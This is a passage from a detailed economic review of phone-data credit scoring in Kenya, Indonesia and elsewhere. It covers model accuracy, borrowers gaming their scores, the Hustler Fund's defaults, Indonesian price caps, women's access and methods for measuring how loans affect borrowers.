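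Björkegren and Grissen did not use the identities of customers' contacts because they were reluctant to make a person's credit depend on whom she knows. They deleted records at random to imitate people who use their phones less. Accuracy began to fall only when 96% of the records were gone, which left spending of around $1 a month.

Chioda and colleagues measured what each source of data added by removing one at a time. Removing basic details such as the type of phone, operating system and email provider lowered the AUC by 0.044. Removing purchases on the delivery app lowered it by 0.028, and removing a commercial score based on phone records lowered it by only 0.009. These drops understate the value of sources that overlap, but they suggest that the card company could have done without phone records with little loss of accuracy. They also partly support the view of the analyst quoted by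 Donovan and Park, who thought a few signs of wealth were largely enough. In the Indian study, iPhone owners had about half the odds of default, and owning an iPhone still predicted repayment after accounting for salary.

Some evidence points the other way. Call logs clearly improved the Indian regression. In China, data on phone use and movements, including GPS location, predicted repayment much better than conventional details such as income and loan history. Adding shopping and social-media data to the phone data hardly improved accuracy but raised the lender's estimated profit. Lu and colleagues estimated that choosing borrowers by their phone data earned 15% more than using conventional data, and that using all the data earned 22% more. A lender can therefore have a commercial reason to keep collecting private data even when it barely improves accuracy.

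Phone companies such as Safaricom hold the less intrusive data, the records of customers' top-ups. A rule that allowed scoring only from top-ups would protect privacy, but it would also favor phone companies over app lenders, unless the phone companies had to share the records at the customer's request.

### Interpretable hybrid scoring

Forests and boosted trees make it harder to tell an applicant why a lender refused her. A logistic regression has one weight per feature, but a prediction from hundreds of trees has no such short list of reasons. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, try to combine the two. They fit a logistic regression, train boosted trees to predict its errors, and add a weighted part of that correction to the original prediction. They then calculate how much of each result comes from the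 regression:

Regression's share = regression's prediction ÷ (regression's prediction + size of the correction)

If the regression estimates an applicant's risk at 30% and the trees add 10 percentage points, her final risk is 40% and the regression's share is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Kanziga and colleagues treat a prediction as fully interpretable if this share is at least 0.9. They consider the regression's weights an inadequate explanation if the share is below 0.7.

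None of the tests used phone logs. One dataset covered 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan and included six months of bills and payments, which a first-time borrower would not have. On this dataset, the hybrid of boosted trees and regression was about as accurate as the trees alone (AUC 0.776 versus 0.775) and more accurate than regression alone (0.719), but 65% of cardholders still fell into the least explainable group.

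The other dataset was a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The model predicted who had a bank account, so its AUC of 0.869 doesn't measure how well it would predict default. Rural people and those with less schooling would more often get a poor explanation. About 66% of rural people fell into the least explainable group, compared with 48% of urban people. The gap by education was wider, as 68% of people with primary schooling or less were in that group, compared with 36% of those with more. Part of this may come from the formula, which tends to give a low regression share to people with a low predicted chance of having an account, and rural people and those with little schooling were less likely to have one.

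For a regulator that wants clear reasons for refusals, plain regression may be good enough. It was only slightly less accurate than the hybrid in the East African data, but the gap was larger in Taiwan. On later customers in South America, the ordinary regression had an AUC of 0.60 and the best random forest had 0.64.

### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

A lender has repayment data only on the people it lends to, so it must train and test its model without outcomes for rejected applicants. This can distort accuracy figures considerably.

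Suppose a score divides 300 applicants into three equal groups, in which 5%, 15% and 50% would default. Across all 300, the AUC is 0.78. If the lender rejects the riskiest group, the AUC among the 200 people it approves is only 0.64. The AUC falls because the applicants who were easiest to identify as risky are gone, even though the score itself hasn't changed. This effect can make phone data look better than it is. If a lender has already used bureau scores to turn people away, those scores will look weak among the remaining borrowers, and almost any new source of data will look good by comparison.

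The comparison in South America was probably fair in this respect, because the phone company accepted people with very good and very bad bureau records. In India, too, the CIBIL score had little to do with whom the lender approved. But simple phone data did not predict approval well either (AUC 0.54), so the lender may have been rejecting people for reasons that do not appear in the data.

This makes one of the Indian study's main conclusions hard to trust. Agarwal and colleagues applied their model to rejected applicants without a CIBIL score and estimated that 36% had a default risk of 10% or less. They conclude that lenders could use phone data to extend credit to such people without adding to defaults. But the lender never lent to them. If it rejected some of them over a suspicious payslip, for example, the model could still have scored them as safe. The same doubt applies to a model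 by Speakman and colleagues that, according to Ots and colleagues, was used to offer credit to a million people whose bank had set their limit at zero.

The best way to find out whether people who would normally be rejected would repay is to lend to them, as a Nigerian lender did in a trial of how loans affect borrowers. Lu and colleagues persuaded a Chinese lender to do this in December 2017. It normally approved 40–45% of applicants, but for three weeks it approved everyone in a random 40% of applicants. Of these 5,214 loans, 59% were still not fully repaid three months after the final due date. The lender lost an average of about $109 per loan, or roughly $570,000 in total, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

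Lu and colleagues had repayment outcomes for all applicants, so they could measure the effect of training models only on approved borrowers. Those models were less accurate and less profitable, and they favored applicants with higher incomes, more education and homes in richer areas. Adding phone, shopping and social-media data made up for much of the loss and led to more approvals for poorer and less-educated applicants. This supports the access view more strongly than the Indian estimate does, because the researchers knew whether the newly approved people had repaid. A lender could get similar evidence more cheaply by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and keeping their first loans small.

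## What happens when a score is put to use

A new lender has no past borrowers to learn from, and an established one has to score customers who know that their phone habits affect their loan limits. Mwesigwa and colleagues studied how firms in Nairobi dealt with both problems. From February to November 2025, Mwesigwa followed four small credit-scoring startups, visited banks and went to industry events. He also held 32 interviews with 30 people, mostly data scientists and bankers. The study uses pseudonyms, and most of its figures come from practitioners' recollections rather than loan records.

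### Scoring before anyone has repaid

The startups' apps rebuild M-Pesa statements from customers' text receipts, but people first have to train the software by labeling messages. One contractor's team labeled 50,000 texts for a Silicon Valley startup and suggested adding categories for sports betting and food. Banks now use similar apps, though a product lead at one bank admitted that the rebuilt statements are not fully accurate.

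The startups collect far more data than their scores use. One chief executive said her firm needed only 20 minutes to produce a profile showing a customer's loans, whether the customer gambles and where they eat. Yet data scientists usually keep fewer than 20 features in a model, and one dismissed rivals' talk of thousands as a "PR exercise". This strengthens the case for limiting data collection, although a firm may need to examine many features to find the few that are useful.

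Lenders cannot tell from any of this who will repay until some loans have fallen due, so they start with an expert scorecard, in which experienced loan officers award points for traits they think matter. A consultant who had worked on early scoring at a large bank called this "expert guesswork".

Lenders' predictions can be badly wrong. The largest startup, called Moonshot in the study, built its first model mainly on how much money had passed through an applicant's accounts in six months. Moonshot expected people with large flows to repay a first loan of Sh500 (about $4) easily, but only about 20% of borrowers repaid. It concluded that people with large flows often owed five or six lenders, cared little about small penalties and paid when it suited them.

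The firm then stopped making simple yes-or-no decisions. If two applicants could each afford Sh20,000 but one had a worrying pattern of phone use, it started that applicant on a smaller loan.

### What a good Gini says about defaults

Lenders use one kind of model for new applicants and another for customers who have already borrowed. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank said that a decent model for new applicants has a Gini of at least 0.3, and a good one for existing customers has 0.6. These correspond to AUCs of 0.65 and 0.80. Existing customers are easier to score because the lender has seen them repay. The figure for new applicants is close to the AUC of scores based on phone records when tested on later customers in South America.

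The Gini measures how well a score ranks people, but the default rate also depends on how many applicants are bad payers and how many the lender approves. Suppose 30% of applicants would default and the lender approves 90%. Even with a perfect score, where the lender rejects only bad payers, 20 of every 90 borrowers default, or 22%. A product lead at another bank complained of scorecards with Ginis of 0.80–0.85 whose borrowers still defaulted at rates of 15–30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues are mistaken when they write that such a Gini should typically produce defaults of 3–6%, and that the actual defaults point to a Gini of 0.25 at most.

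The table gives default rates among approved borrowers for imperfect scores, assuming that the scores of good and bad payers each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Share of applicants approved | Gini 0.8, 30% would default | Gini 0.8, 10% would default | Gini 0.3, 30% would default | Gini 0.3, 10% would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 21% | 6% |
| 70% | 12% | 2% | 24% | 7% |
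| 90% | 23% | 5% | 28% | 9% |

The default rate can therefore be 23% with a strong score and 6% with a weak one. The product lead's scorecard may still have been bad, since a Gini measured on old loans often falls on new ones. The bank would need to recalculate the Gini on the new loans to find out.

### Why lenders need repeat customers

The same product lead thought that even a good scorecard might only cut defaults among new borrowers from 20% to 15% or 10%. Lenders can accept this because borrowers who repay their first loan tend to keep repaying.

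A lender that charges a 15% fee and recovers nothing from defaulters breaks even at a default rate of about 13% (0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1). This excludes all other costs, such as staff, data, taxes and interest on the money it lends.

If a lender makes 1,000 first loans of 100, each due back at 115, and 20% default, it lends 100,000 and gets back 800 × 115 = 92,000, a loss of 8,000. If all 800 repayers then borrow another 100 and 5% default, it gets back 760 × 115 = 87,400 on 80,000 lent, a gain of 7,400. It is still down 600 after two rounds. A third round on the same terms earns about 7,000 and puts it ahead.

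Profit therefore depends on repeat borrowing. If only half the repayers came back, the second round would earn 3,700. If they all came back and borrowed 200 each, it would earn 14,800, which helps explain why lenders raise limits so readily. A more accurate score would also help, since cutting first-loan defaults from 20% to 15% would reduce the initial loss from 8,000 to 2,250. But a lender in this position still has a strong financial reason to get people who repay to borrow again, whether or not another loan is good for them.

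### Gaming and drift

A score is based on data from people who were using their phones normally, but some borrowers change their habits once they work out what raises their limits. A Kenyan bank found that customers were moving money through their accounts more often to qualify for larger loans. It responded by capping how far activity could raise a limit and basing 85% of the final score on credit-bureau data.

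Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a way to build scores that are harder to game. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded phone use much as a loan app does. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead. In some weeks they paid people to change one habit, for example 3 shillings for each text sent, to learn how easily people could change it.

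Texts were very easy to fake. The cost estimates in the August 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) imply that a reward of one US cent per action would lead people to send about 29 extra texts a week, but to make only about two extra calls and receive one.

An ordinary model chooses the weights that best fit people's normal behavior. The new method first predicts how people will respond to the weights:

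Change in a habit = weight on the habit ÷ cost of changing it

It then sets the weights to predict best after everyone has made these changes. An informative habit therefore gets less weight the easier it is to fake.

In the final weeks of the experiment, people could earn up to Sh1,000 if the app classified them from their phone use as having, say, a high income. Some of them saw the formula. Showing people the formula reduced the performance of ordinary models by 23% on average, and that of the new method by about 8%. A lender might therefore be able to explain its scoring to customers without losing much accuracy. However, the experiment is weaker evidence about loans than about people faking their behavior, because nobody had to repay anything and the simple income model explained only about 2% of the differences in income to begin with.

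Björkegren and colleagues also estimate that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for those at the 10th. A score that people can game may thus favor those with the time and skill to do it.

Scores also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to manipulate them, because prices, jobs and phone habits change. Data scientists call this drift, and they usually correct it by refitting the model on data from recent borrowers. One large Kenyan bank keeps at least 25 models and updates those for existing customers every month. Moonshot has at least 15 and updates them less regularly, preferring to work on its assumptions about how borrowers think.

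Refitting a scoring model may not stop customers from gaming it, because they can adapt to each new version. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show the danger, a model refitted only on the latest data alternated between relying heavily on an easily faked habit and largely ignoring it. A model refitted on all past data took more than a thousand rounds to come close to a stable rule.

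### Recycled numbers and shared phones

Lenders often identify borrowers by phone number, but phone companies reissue numbers that have been inactive for a while. A former platform manager at a large phone company described the problem of a number that has had six or seven owners, most of whom used digital loans. The newest owner can inherit a previous owner's bad credit record, and sometimes the debt and blacklisting too. The manager said lenders often fail to track changes of ownership.

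The opposite problem arises when several people share one phone. Moonshot gives each handset an identifier and checks whether other people have used it to borrow. Its data scientist described a phone used for 20 applications in ten days under four different numbers. That could well be fraud, but Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that families and neighbors often share phones in rural areas and among poor people in cities, the customers these lenders say they want to reach. The study does not report how many honest applicants such checks turn away. Lenders could reduce the harm by asking flagged applicants for proof of identity before refusing them.

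### Kenya's Hustler Fund

William Ruto campaigned for Kenya's presidency in 2022 as a champion of "hustlers", the small traders and casual workers whom banks tend to avoid. His government launched the Hustler Fund on November 30 of that year. It lends Sh500 to Sh50,000 by phone for 14 days at 8% a year and holds back 5% of each loan as savings.

Interest for 14 days is only 0.3% of the loan. By the arithmetic above, this covers the fund's losses only if no more than about three borrowers in 1,000 default. If more defaulted, the fund was bound to need public money.

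The fund also removed some of the usual defenses against default. A platform manager at a phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing scores shut out most Kenyans, so the fund's designers left out two important signals, sports betting and the amount of money passing through an account. The president announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus.

*Failing the Hustlers* (2025), a report by the Kenya Human Rights Commission (KHRC), an advocacy group, puts the default rate at 68.3% and calls for the government to scrap the fund. Mwesigwa and colleagues repeat the figure, but it dates from December 2022. The first loans fell due on December 14, and KHRC's repayment data end on December 20, when no loan could have been more than six days late. The figure appears to be 100% minus the lowest repayment rate that week, which was about 32%. The highest was 59%.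 Wycliffe Oparanya, the minister responsible, reasonably objected that "the fund was just weeks old" (The Standard, *Why civil society wants Hustler Fund scrapped*).

By June 2023 the fund had lent Sh32 billion, of which Sh10.95 billion, or 34%, was unpaid. About Sh8.2 billion, or 26% of everything lent, was more than 90 days late. However, the auditor general found the fund's records too incomplete to give an opinion on its accounts.

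The default rate is much higher if we count people instead of money. Those late debts consisted of 14.2 million loans, and presumably few people had more than one, because the fund freezes a borrower's account after 30 days of default. Even by September 2024, only 23.3 million people had signed up, so roughly 60% or more of the fund's customers had defaulted by mid-2023. KHRC's figure was premature, but it may have been close as a share of people.

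Repeat borrowing explains most of the difference between the two measures. Someone who borrows and repays 20 times adds 20 loans to the total lent, while someone who defaults on her first loan adds one. The government says the fund has lent Sh90 billion to 28 million people, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Hustler Fund Disbursements Hit Sh90bn* (2026). Beja, in *State introduces incentive to boost Hustler Fund repayment amid growing defaults*, puts defaults at about Sh12.5 billion. That is 14% of the money lent. But the ministry said in 2025 that it had put only Sh14 billion into the fund and lent it out repeatedly, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Govt Defends Hustler Fund Against KHRC Report Alleging Failure*. Defaults equal nearly 90% of that sum.

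People who have studied or worked on the fund disagree about why so many borrowers defaulted. The platform manager blames the missing signals and the lack of bureau listing, and says the companies involved saw the fund as a political promise, not a business. KHRC argues that many borrowers took the money as a reward for their votes. It also says the loans were too small and too short-term to build a business, and that borrowers could escape a frozen account by switching phone companies. One borrower who asked, "What will they do to me?" seemed to expect no penalty for defaulting.

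Administrative failures also played some part. The auditor general found that the fund had lent Sh465 million to about 808,000 people before they signed up, according to Mwanaspoti's *800,000 get 'Hustler' loans outside system*. Even if all of these people defaulted, their loans would account for under 6% of the late loans.

Politics alone is not a convincing explanation for the low repayment. Kenya's Women Enterprise Fund is also a state scheme, and it recovered about 92% of its money over five years, though it lends through groups whose members know one another. When Moonshot, a private firm, made Sh500 loans with an untested model, only about 20% of borrowers repaid. Very low repayment may be common when any lender offers tiny loans to millions of strangers.

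The effects of the scoring and the penalties are harder to separate, because the fund weakened both at once. If the lack of penalties caused most of the defaults, that would support the extraction view's claim that lenders rely more on pressure than on prediction. If the missing signals did, that would support the access view's reliance on data. The government could help separate the two by first reporting new defaulters to the credit bureaus only in some randomly chosen areas. It also knows little about whether defaulters were unable or unwilling to pay. In The Eastleigh Voice's *No evidence to support Sh6 billion Hustler Fund write-off*, the auditor general asks whether officials can show that the borrowers are untraceable or too poor to repay.

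The fund now lends more to its reliable customers, as commercial lenders do. In November 2026 Ruto added Sh5 billion to the fund and raised limits for 4.5 million regular borrowers, with individual loans of up to Sh150,000, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Government Adds Sh5bn to Hustler Fund* (2026). Those borrowers are about one in six of the people the fund says it has reached.

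## Who gains access to credit, and what price caps do to it

Phone-based lenders reach some people whom banks leave out, but mostly not the poorest. In most studies, people who can get these loans are younger, better educated and better off than the average person in their country. A price cap can narrow access further, because lenders tend to stop serving groups whose default losses they cannot cover with fees.

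### Who takes the loans

Robinson and colleagues put take-up of digital loans at about 34–70% in most samples of eligible people, which is high compared with traditional microcredit. But the loans vary widely in size. The 70% figure is for airtime advances in Haiti that averaged 50 US cents, while only 12% of mobile-money agents in Myanmar took loans that averaged $1,166. In Nigeria 85% of the sample borrowed, but the researchers had chosen people who had recently installed the lender's app.

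| Sample | Took a loan | Women | Years of schooling (national average) | Yearly income or spending (GDP per person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, M-Shwari | 34% in 18 months | 52% | 10.8 (6.6) | $2,140 ($1,832) |
| Malawi, Kutchova | 35% in 11 months | 47% | 11.6 (4.7) | $2,460 ($625) |
| Myanmar, mobile-money agents | 12% in 13 months | 56% | 13 (5.0) | $12,250 ($1,400) |
| Haiti, airtime | 70% in 11 months | 45% | – | – |
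| Nigeria, loan app | 85% in 3 months | 24% | 14.2 (6.7) | $1,600–3,300 ($2,097) |
| Mexico, online loans | – | 44% | – | $1,170 ($8,348) |
| Ghana, farm loans | 60% in 6 months | 27% | 7.3 (–) | $1,300 in crop sales (–) |

Part of the gap in schooling reflects age. Except for the Ghanaian farmers, the samples had average ages between 30 and 38, while national averages include older people who had less chance to go to school. GDP per person is only a rough guide to what people earn or spend. Mexico looks like an exception, but the reported income is surprisingly low for a lender that accepted only people with a formal job and a bank account. The M-Shwari and Kutchova studies covered people near the cut-off score for a loan. The typical customer scores higher and may well be richer.

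Many people are excluded before they can apply for a loan. App lenders require a smartphone with enough recorded activity to score. M-Shwari works on simpler phones but required a history with M-Pesa. People who don't meet these requirements aren't counted as rejected applicants, so an app that approves most applicants can still exclude most of a country's poor. A more accurate score would not help them, although phone records can rank people without a credit file nearly as well as people with one.

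Many borrowers were not new to credit, either. Crossing the M-Shwari cut-off raised the share of people with an M-Shwari loan by 24 percentage points, but the share with a loan from any source by only 10. More than half of the additional M-Shwari borrowers would therefore have had a loan from another source anyway. They could still be better off if M-Shwari replaced a moneylender, but access to credit grew by less than the number of customers suggests.

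### What credit records in Indonesia show

The most detailed evidence on what happens to borrowers afterward comes from Indonesia, where many digital lenders are peer-to-peer platforms that channel money from investors and banks to borrowers. *The Rise and Regulation of Digital Credit* (Alibhai, Breza and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank study, followed the private credit bureau records of more than 139,000 people, a representative sample of those with consumer loans. By the end of the study period, more than 40% of them had at least one loan from a digital lender.

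Digital lenders reached many households that had not used a bank before, but they provided only a small share of all consumer credit. Their loans were mostly for consumption, and their geographical reach was limited. Nikkei Asia's *Millions of Indonesians fall into digital debt trap as spending power wanes* reports that Java has about 56% of Indonesia's population but almost 80% of borrower accounts. It also says that 137 million Indonesians, about two-thirds of those over 15, owed money to digital platforms in September 2024. That figure is almost certainly the number of accounts, not people. If two-thirds of adults owed money to platforms, platform customers would make up at least two-thirds of all borrowers, far above their share in the credit records.

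Alibhai and colleagues found that "a substantial share" of borrowers moved from expensive digital loans to cheaper conventional ones. This is evidence against the extraction view, on which one digital loan leads only to more digital loans. It is weaker evidence that the digital loans helped borrowers get the conventional ones, because many of the borrowers are young and some would have qualified for a bank loan anyway as their earnings rose. The records also leave out people whom every lender refused.

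People whose first loan came from a digital lender defaulted 5 to 7 percentage points more often than people who started with a conventional loan. Digital lenders accept people whom banks would turn down, so the loans themselves may not have caused the extra defaults. The higher risk persisted even after borrowers moved to cheaper credit, so the price of their current loan cannot fully explain it. These borrowers may have had less stable incomes all along, which would fit the access view, or still have been paying off old digital debts, which would fit the extraction view. In either case, a bank should not treat a repaid digital loan as equivalent to a repaid bank loan.

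### Indonesia's price cap

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) caps platforms' daily charges on consumer loans at 0.3% of the loan for terms of up to six months and 0.2% for longer terms, under its *Penyelenggaraan Layanan Pendanaan Bersama Berbasis Teknologi Informasi* (2025). The 0.3% cap was still in force in November 2026, according to Saputra's *OJK Sebut Penurunan Bunga Fintech Lending Bertujuan Kurangi Beban Biaya Borrower* (2026).

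Some older articles give lower figures for 2025 and 2026 because OJK had announced cuts that it did not fully carry out. Before OJK set a limit, the lenders' association had its own cap, which it lowered from 0.8% to 0.4% a day in 2021 (Tang, Virgiany and colleagues, *Fintech 2026*, 2026). OJK cut the limit to 0.3% in January 2024 and planned to lower it to 0.2% in 2025 and 0.1% in 2026. But on 31 December 2024, OJK's *Penyesuaian Batasan Manfaat Ekonomi serta Penguatan Pengaturan Pinjaman Daring* (2024) kept 0.3% for short loans and applied 0.2% only to longer ones. OJK said that the economy still needed more lending, that platforms needed investors' money, and that it wanted to improve access for people other lenders do not serve.

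Some platforms had lobbied for this. The head of Easycash asked OJK to keep the 0.3% limit, saying it would preserve credit for people with little or no access to banks. The head of KTA Kilat, another licensed platform, told Nikkei Asia he would rather let the market set prices. Easycash's request suggests that at least one large lender could operate under the 0.3% limit.

The cap is high compared with what banks charge. It allows lenders to charge 9% on a 30-day loan, or about 110% a year without compounding. M-Shwari's 7.5% fee would be legal in Indonesia under the present cap but not under a cap of 0.2% a day. Kutchova's 10% for 15 days would be more than twice the present limit.

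The limit covers interest and most fees, but not late penalties or taxes. Penalties have their own daily limits, and interest, fees and penalties together may not exceed the amount borrowed, according to Tang and colleagues. The daily rate applies to the original loan, even after the borrower has repaid part of it. Someone who repays a six-month loan in equal monthly installments can therefore pay about 0.5% a day on what she still owes.

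A price cap can also keep prices up, because lenders may all charge the maximum, even to customers who would otherwise get a better offer. Indonesia's competition commission treated the association's cap as a possible agreement among competitors and fined 97 lenders a total of Rp755 billion (about $41 million) over their rates. A court annulled the fines in October 2026 because the lenders had followed their regulator's direction (Saputra, 2026, *Pengadilan Batalkan Putusan KPPU, Denda Rp 755 Miliar ke 97 Fintech Pinjol*). That reasoning does not settle whether the cap kept prices up. The legal process was still under way in mid-November (Saputra, 2026, *Pengadilan Niaga Batalkan Putusan KPPU Soal Suku Bunga Pinjol, Begini Respons OJK*).

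### How a cap shuts out new borrowers

A lender with no limit on its prices can charge a risky group more and use the extra income to cover the defaults. With a cap, it can only do this up to a point. If it recovers nothing from defaulters and has no other costs, a single loan breaks even at:

Default rate = charge ÷ (1 + charge)

A charge of 9% covers a default rate of about 8% (0.09 ÷ 1.09). New borrowers often default at much higher rates, so lenders depend on repeat loans.

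The table shows how much harder this becomes as the cap falls. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example of repeat lending, that 20% of borrowers default on their first loan and 5% on each later one, and that everyone who repays borrows the same amount again.

| Daily cap | Charge for 30 days | Highest default rate on a single loan | Repeat loans needed to recover first-loan losses |
|---|---|---|---|
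| 0.8% | 24% | 19% | 1 |
| 0.4% | 12% | 11% | 3 |
| 0.3% | 9% | 8% | 5 |
| 0.2% | 6% | 6% | Never recovers them |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3% | Never recovers them |

At 0.2% a day, the lender still earns a little on each repeat loan, but customers drop out too quickly for those earnings to cover its losses on the first round. To break even, it would have to make later loans bigger or find safer new customers. Other costs make the real limits tighter. On a 30-day loan of Rp500,000 (about $27), the present cap leaves the lender at most Rp45,000 to cover all its costs.

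Lenders can soften the effect by lengthening their loans. At 0.3% a day, a 90-day loan brings in 27%, enough to cover a default rate of 21%. A daily cap gives lenders a reason to offer longer loans, even to people who only need money for a week.

Alibhai and colleagues found the predicted effect in Indonesia. OJK intended its price caps to support financial inclusion, but lending to new borrowers contracted sharply. Platforms could no longer price for risk, so they shifted new lending toward existing borrowers, who were safer and more profitable.

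Total lending is a poor measure of how many new borrowers gain access to credit. Outstanding platform loans grew by about 26% in the year to March 2026 (Tasyarani, 2026, *P2P lending surges in March, but bad loans still high*), but the number of new borrowers could still have fallen if existing customers borrowed more.

The caps may not explain the whole contraction. KTA Kilat's monthly lending fell from Rp300 billion before the pandemic to Rp60 billion in 2024, and the company attributed its caution to the weak economy and the need to protect its profits. It is also unclear whether the rejected applicants went without credit, borrowed from relatives, or turned to illegal apps, which ignore the caps.

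### Whether the lost loans were worth making

Some of the lost lending may have been unwise. Alibhai and colleagues write that fewer unsecured loans to new borrowers in big cities "may have been prudent from a risk-management perspective". This is plausible, given how often people who start with a digital lender go on to default. But if 20% of a group would default, a lender that stops serving the group avoids 20 defaults for every 100 applicants and turns away 80 people who would have repaid. Risky applicants also lose access under the cap whether they need the money for a sick child or a new phone.

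More recent figures give little sign that the cap has made lending prudent. The Jakarta Post's *Rp 101 trillion fintech loans raise youth debt concerns* (2026) reports that loans more than 90 days late rose from 2.77% of the outstanding total in March 2025 to 4.52% a year later, and blames aggressive lending to vulnerable people, especially the young. Saputra puts the rate at 5.36% in November 2026. The cap on short loans did not change over this period, so it probably didn't cause the increase, but it didn't prevent it either. An OJK official told Saputra that lower charges should help borrowers repay, which may be true, but other factors have evidently outweighed this effect.

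OJK also has a rule aimed more directly at affordability. From 2026, a consumer's monthly repayments to all lenders, including banks, should take up no more than 30% of her income, down from 40% in 2025. Someone earning Rp3 million a month (about $165) could repay Rp900,000. If she has no other debts and borrows at the maximum price, she could take a 30-day loan of about Rp826,000. The rule does less to limit the total cost of borrowing, since she could instead take a six-month installment loan of about Rp3.5 million and pay about Rp1.9 million in charges.

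Rp3 million is also the minimum monthly income for borrowers under the new rules. Platforms must apply this to new borrowers and renewals by January 1, 2027, and must check evidence such as a payslip or bank statement. OJK's decisions seem to conflict. It kept the price cap at 0.3% to help people without other access to credit, but in the same announcement it introduced an income floor that will exclude the poorest of them. The floor also requires proof of income from people without payslips, whom phone-based scoring was supposed to help.

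The case of Fia Arista, a shop worker in West Java interviewed by Nikkei Asia, shows why a regulator might still want an income floor. She earned Rp1.2 million a month and had borrowed from one platform to repay another until she owed ten times her income. The floor would have kept her from taking on this debt, at least from licensed lenders. It would also exclude someone on the same wage who borrowed once for an emergency and repaid on time. The 30% limit seems a better way to distinguish these two borrowers, provided lenders can see all of an applicant's debts.

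In October 2026, OJK also dropped the limit in the 2025 rules that barred a borrower from having loans with more than three platforms at once, according to *OJK Hapus Batas Pinjaman di 3 Fintech Lending, Risiko Kredit Tetap Diawasi* (Saputra, 2026). The change gives existing customers more places to borrow but does little for people who cannot get a first loan.

### Kenya's cap on bank loans

Kenya tried a much lower cap in 2016 but exempted M-Shwari's loans. When the law took effect, banks could charge at most 14.5% a year, compared with market rates of about 18%, according to the research library Altiorem's summary of *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing* (Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj, 2026). The paper uses M-Shwari's customer records to study who gained and who lost.

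Lending on M-Shwari rose overall, but its safest borrowers moved toward the cheaper bank loans. M-Shwari raised their credit limits to try to keep them. Riskier customers saved more, which Narayanan and colleagues interpret as an effort to earn higher limits. The same law set a minimum interest rate of about 6% on deposits, including M-Shwari's, which may also have encouraged saving.

The researchers then used a model to estimate what would have happened without the exemption. In the model, a cap on every lender ends all credit for high-risk borrowers and does much more harm than the actual law, which left people slightly worse off overall. A 30-day loan at 14.5% a year earns about 1.2%, so the lender loses money if much more than 1% of borrowers default. About 7% of the M-Shwari loans in Robinson and colleagues' review ended in default.

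Lenders might still serve risky borrowers under a higher price cap. Indonesia's cap on short loans is more than seven times as high as Kenya's was, and lending there has continued to grow. The Kenyan results are stronger evidence against applying a bank's price cap to tiny short-term loans than against capping their price at all. They also show that the safest borrowers benefited from cheaper credit.

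### Women's access

Women often have less to show a bank because the house or land may be in a husband's name, and a small informal business has irregular income and no credit file. CGAP's *How Has Regulating Digital Lending Enhanced Women's Credit in Indonesia?* argues that digital platforms help by assessing borrowers on transactions and behavior instead of collateral. About half of the platforms' borrowers in Indonesia are women. One platform, Amartha, lent more than Rp17 trillion to 2.2 million women with very small businesses between 2016 and 2023, an average of nearly Rp8 million each over the period.

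These figures show that digital lenders can reach many women, but they only weakly support CGAP's suggestion that regulation improved women's access, because CGAP does not compare women's borrowing before and after the rules. Amartha is a microfinance platform that serves only women, so its reach may be due as much to that choice as to its scoring. The new minimum income of Rp3 million a month could also undo some of the progress, since women with irregular earnings may struggle to prove they earn that much. Borrowers must also use their own device, a rule that is meant to prevent identity fraud but excludes people who share a phone.

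Elsewhere, women are often underrepresented before scoring begins. Men make up about 60% of the mobile-money network that Kutchova draws on in Malawi, and they use mobile money more, which further increases their advantage in getting credit. Only 24% of the Nigerian loan-app sample were women. The more balanced samples in other countries are not good evidence of equal access, because several research teams deliberately recruited similar numbers of men and women. Robinson and colleagues report that the loans' effects in Malawi and Nigeria did not differ by gender, but this finding covers only people who could get a loan.

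A scoring model that ignores an applicant's sex can still be unfair to women. Suppose that 30% of men who make few calls default, compared with 10% of men who make many calls. Among women, 10% default however much they call. If 80% of past borrowers were men, and men and women were equally likely to make few calls, the model would put the risk of anyone who makes few calls at 26% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%). A lender with a cut-off of 20% would then refuse women who make few calls, even though their risk is only 10%. With a separate model for women, it would approve them and make money on the loans.

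Blumenstock and colleagues were testing separate credit-scoring models for women and men in the Dominican Republic when Robinson and colleagues wrote their review. Early results suggested that up to 80% of women would get a higher score from a model built for women than from a standard one. A higher score leads to a loan only if it passes the lender's cut-off, and the lender still has to find out whether these women repay. Separate models can also give a man and a woman with identical phone records different scores, which some people would regard as discrimination even if the predictions are more accurate.

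A more direct test for bias would compare men and women who had the same score and received the same loan. If the women defaulted less, the score understates how reliably they repay. Robinson and colleagues report no such comparison for the eight products they review, although a lender that records its customers' sex could make one from its own files. The comparison would still miss women the lender had refused, unless the lender approved a random sample of them.

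## What experiments found about borrowers' welfare

Small digital loans do not seem to make the average borrower worse off, and they may help a little. The evidence comes from a few studies of large, well-known lenders, and it provides much less information about the borrowers who fare worst.

People who borrow differ from people who don't, so simply comparing them is misleading. Some borrow because a child is ill or a job has ended, which makes loans look harmful. Lenders also pick applicants with better prospects, which makes loans look helpful. Researchers need a comparison group that didn't get loans for reasons unrelated to their circumstances or prospects.

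### Two ways to find a comparison group

One way to measure how loans affect borrowers is for the lender to approve applicants at random, regardless of their scores. With enough applicants, the approved and unapproved groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so later differences between them come from the loan offer. This works only if researchers keep everyone in the comparison, including approved people who never borrow and borrowers who default.

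The other way to measure the effect of access to loans uses a lender's score cut-off. A customer one point above the cut-off is nearly the same as a customer one point below it, but only the first can borrow. Researchers fit a trend to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the two trends at the cut-off. This design, called regression discontinuity, needs no experiment. It works only if customers cannot push their own scores over the cut-off, and its results apply only to people near it.

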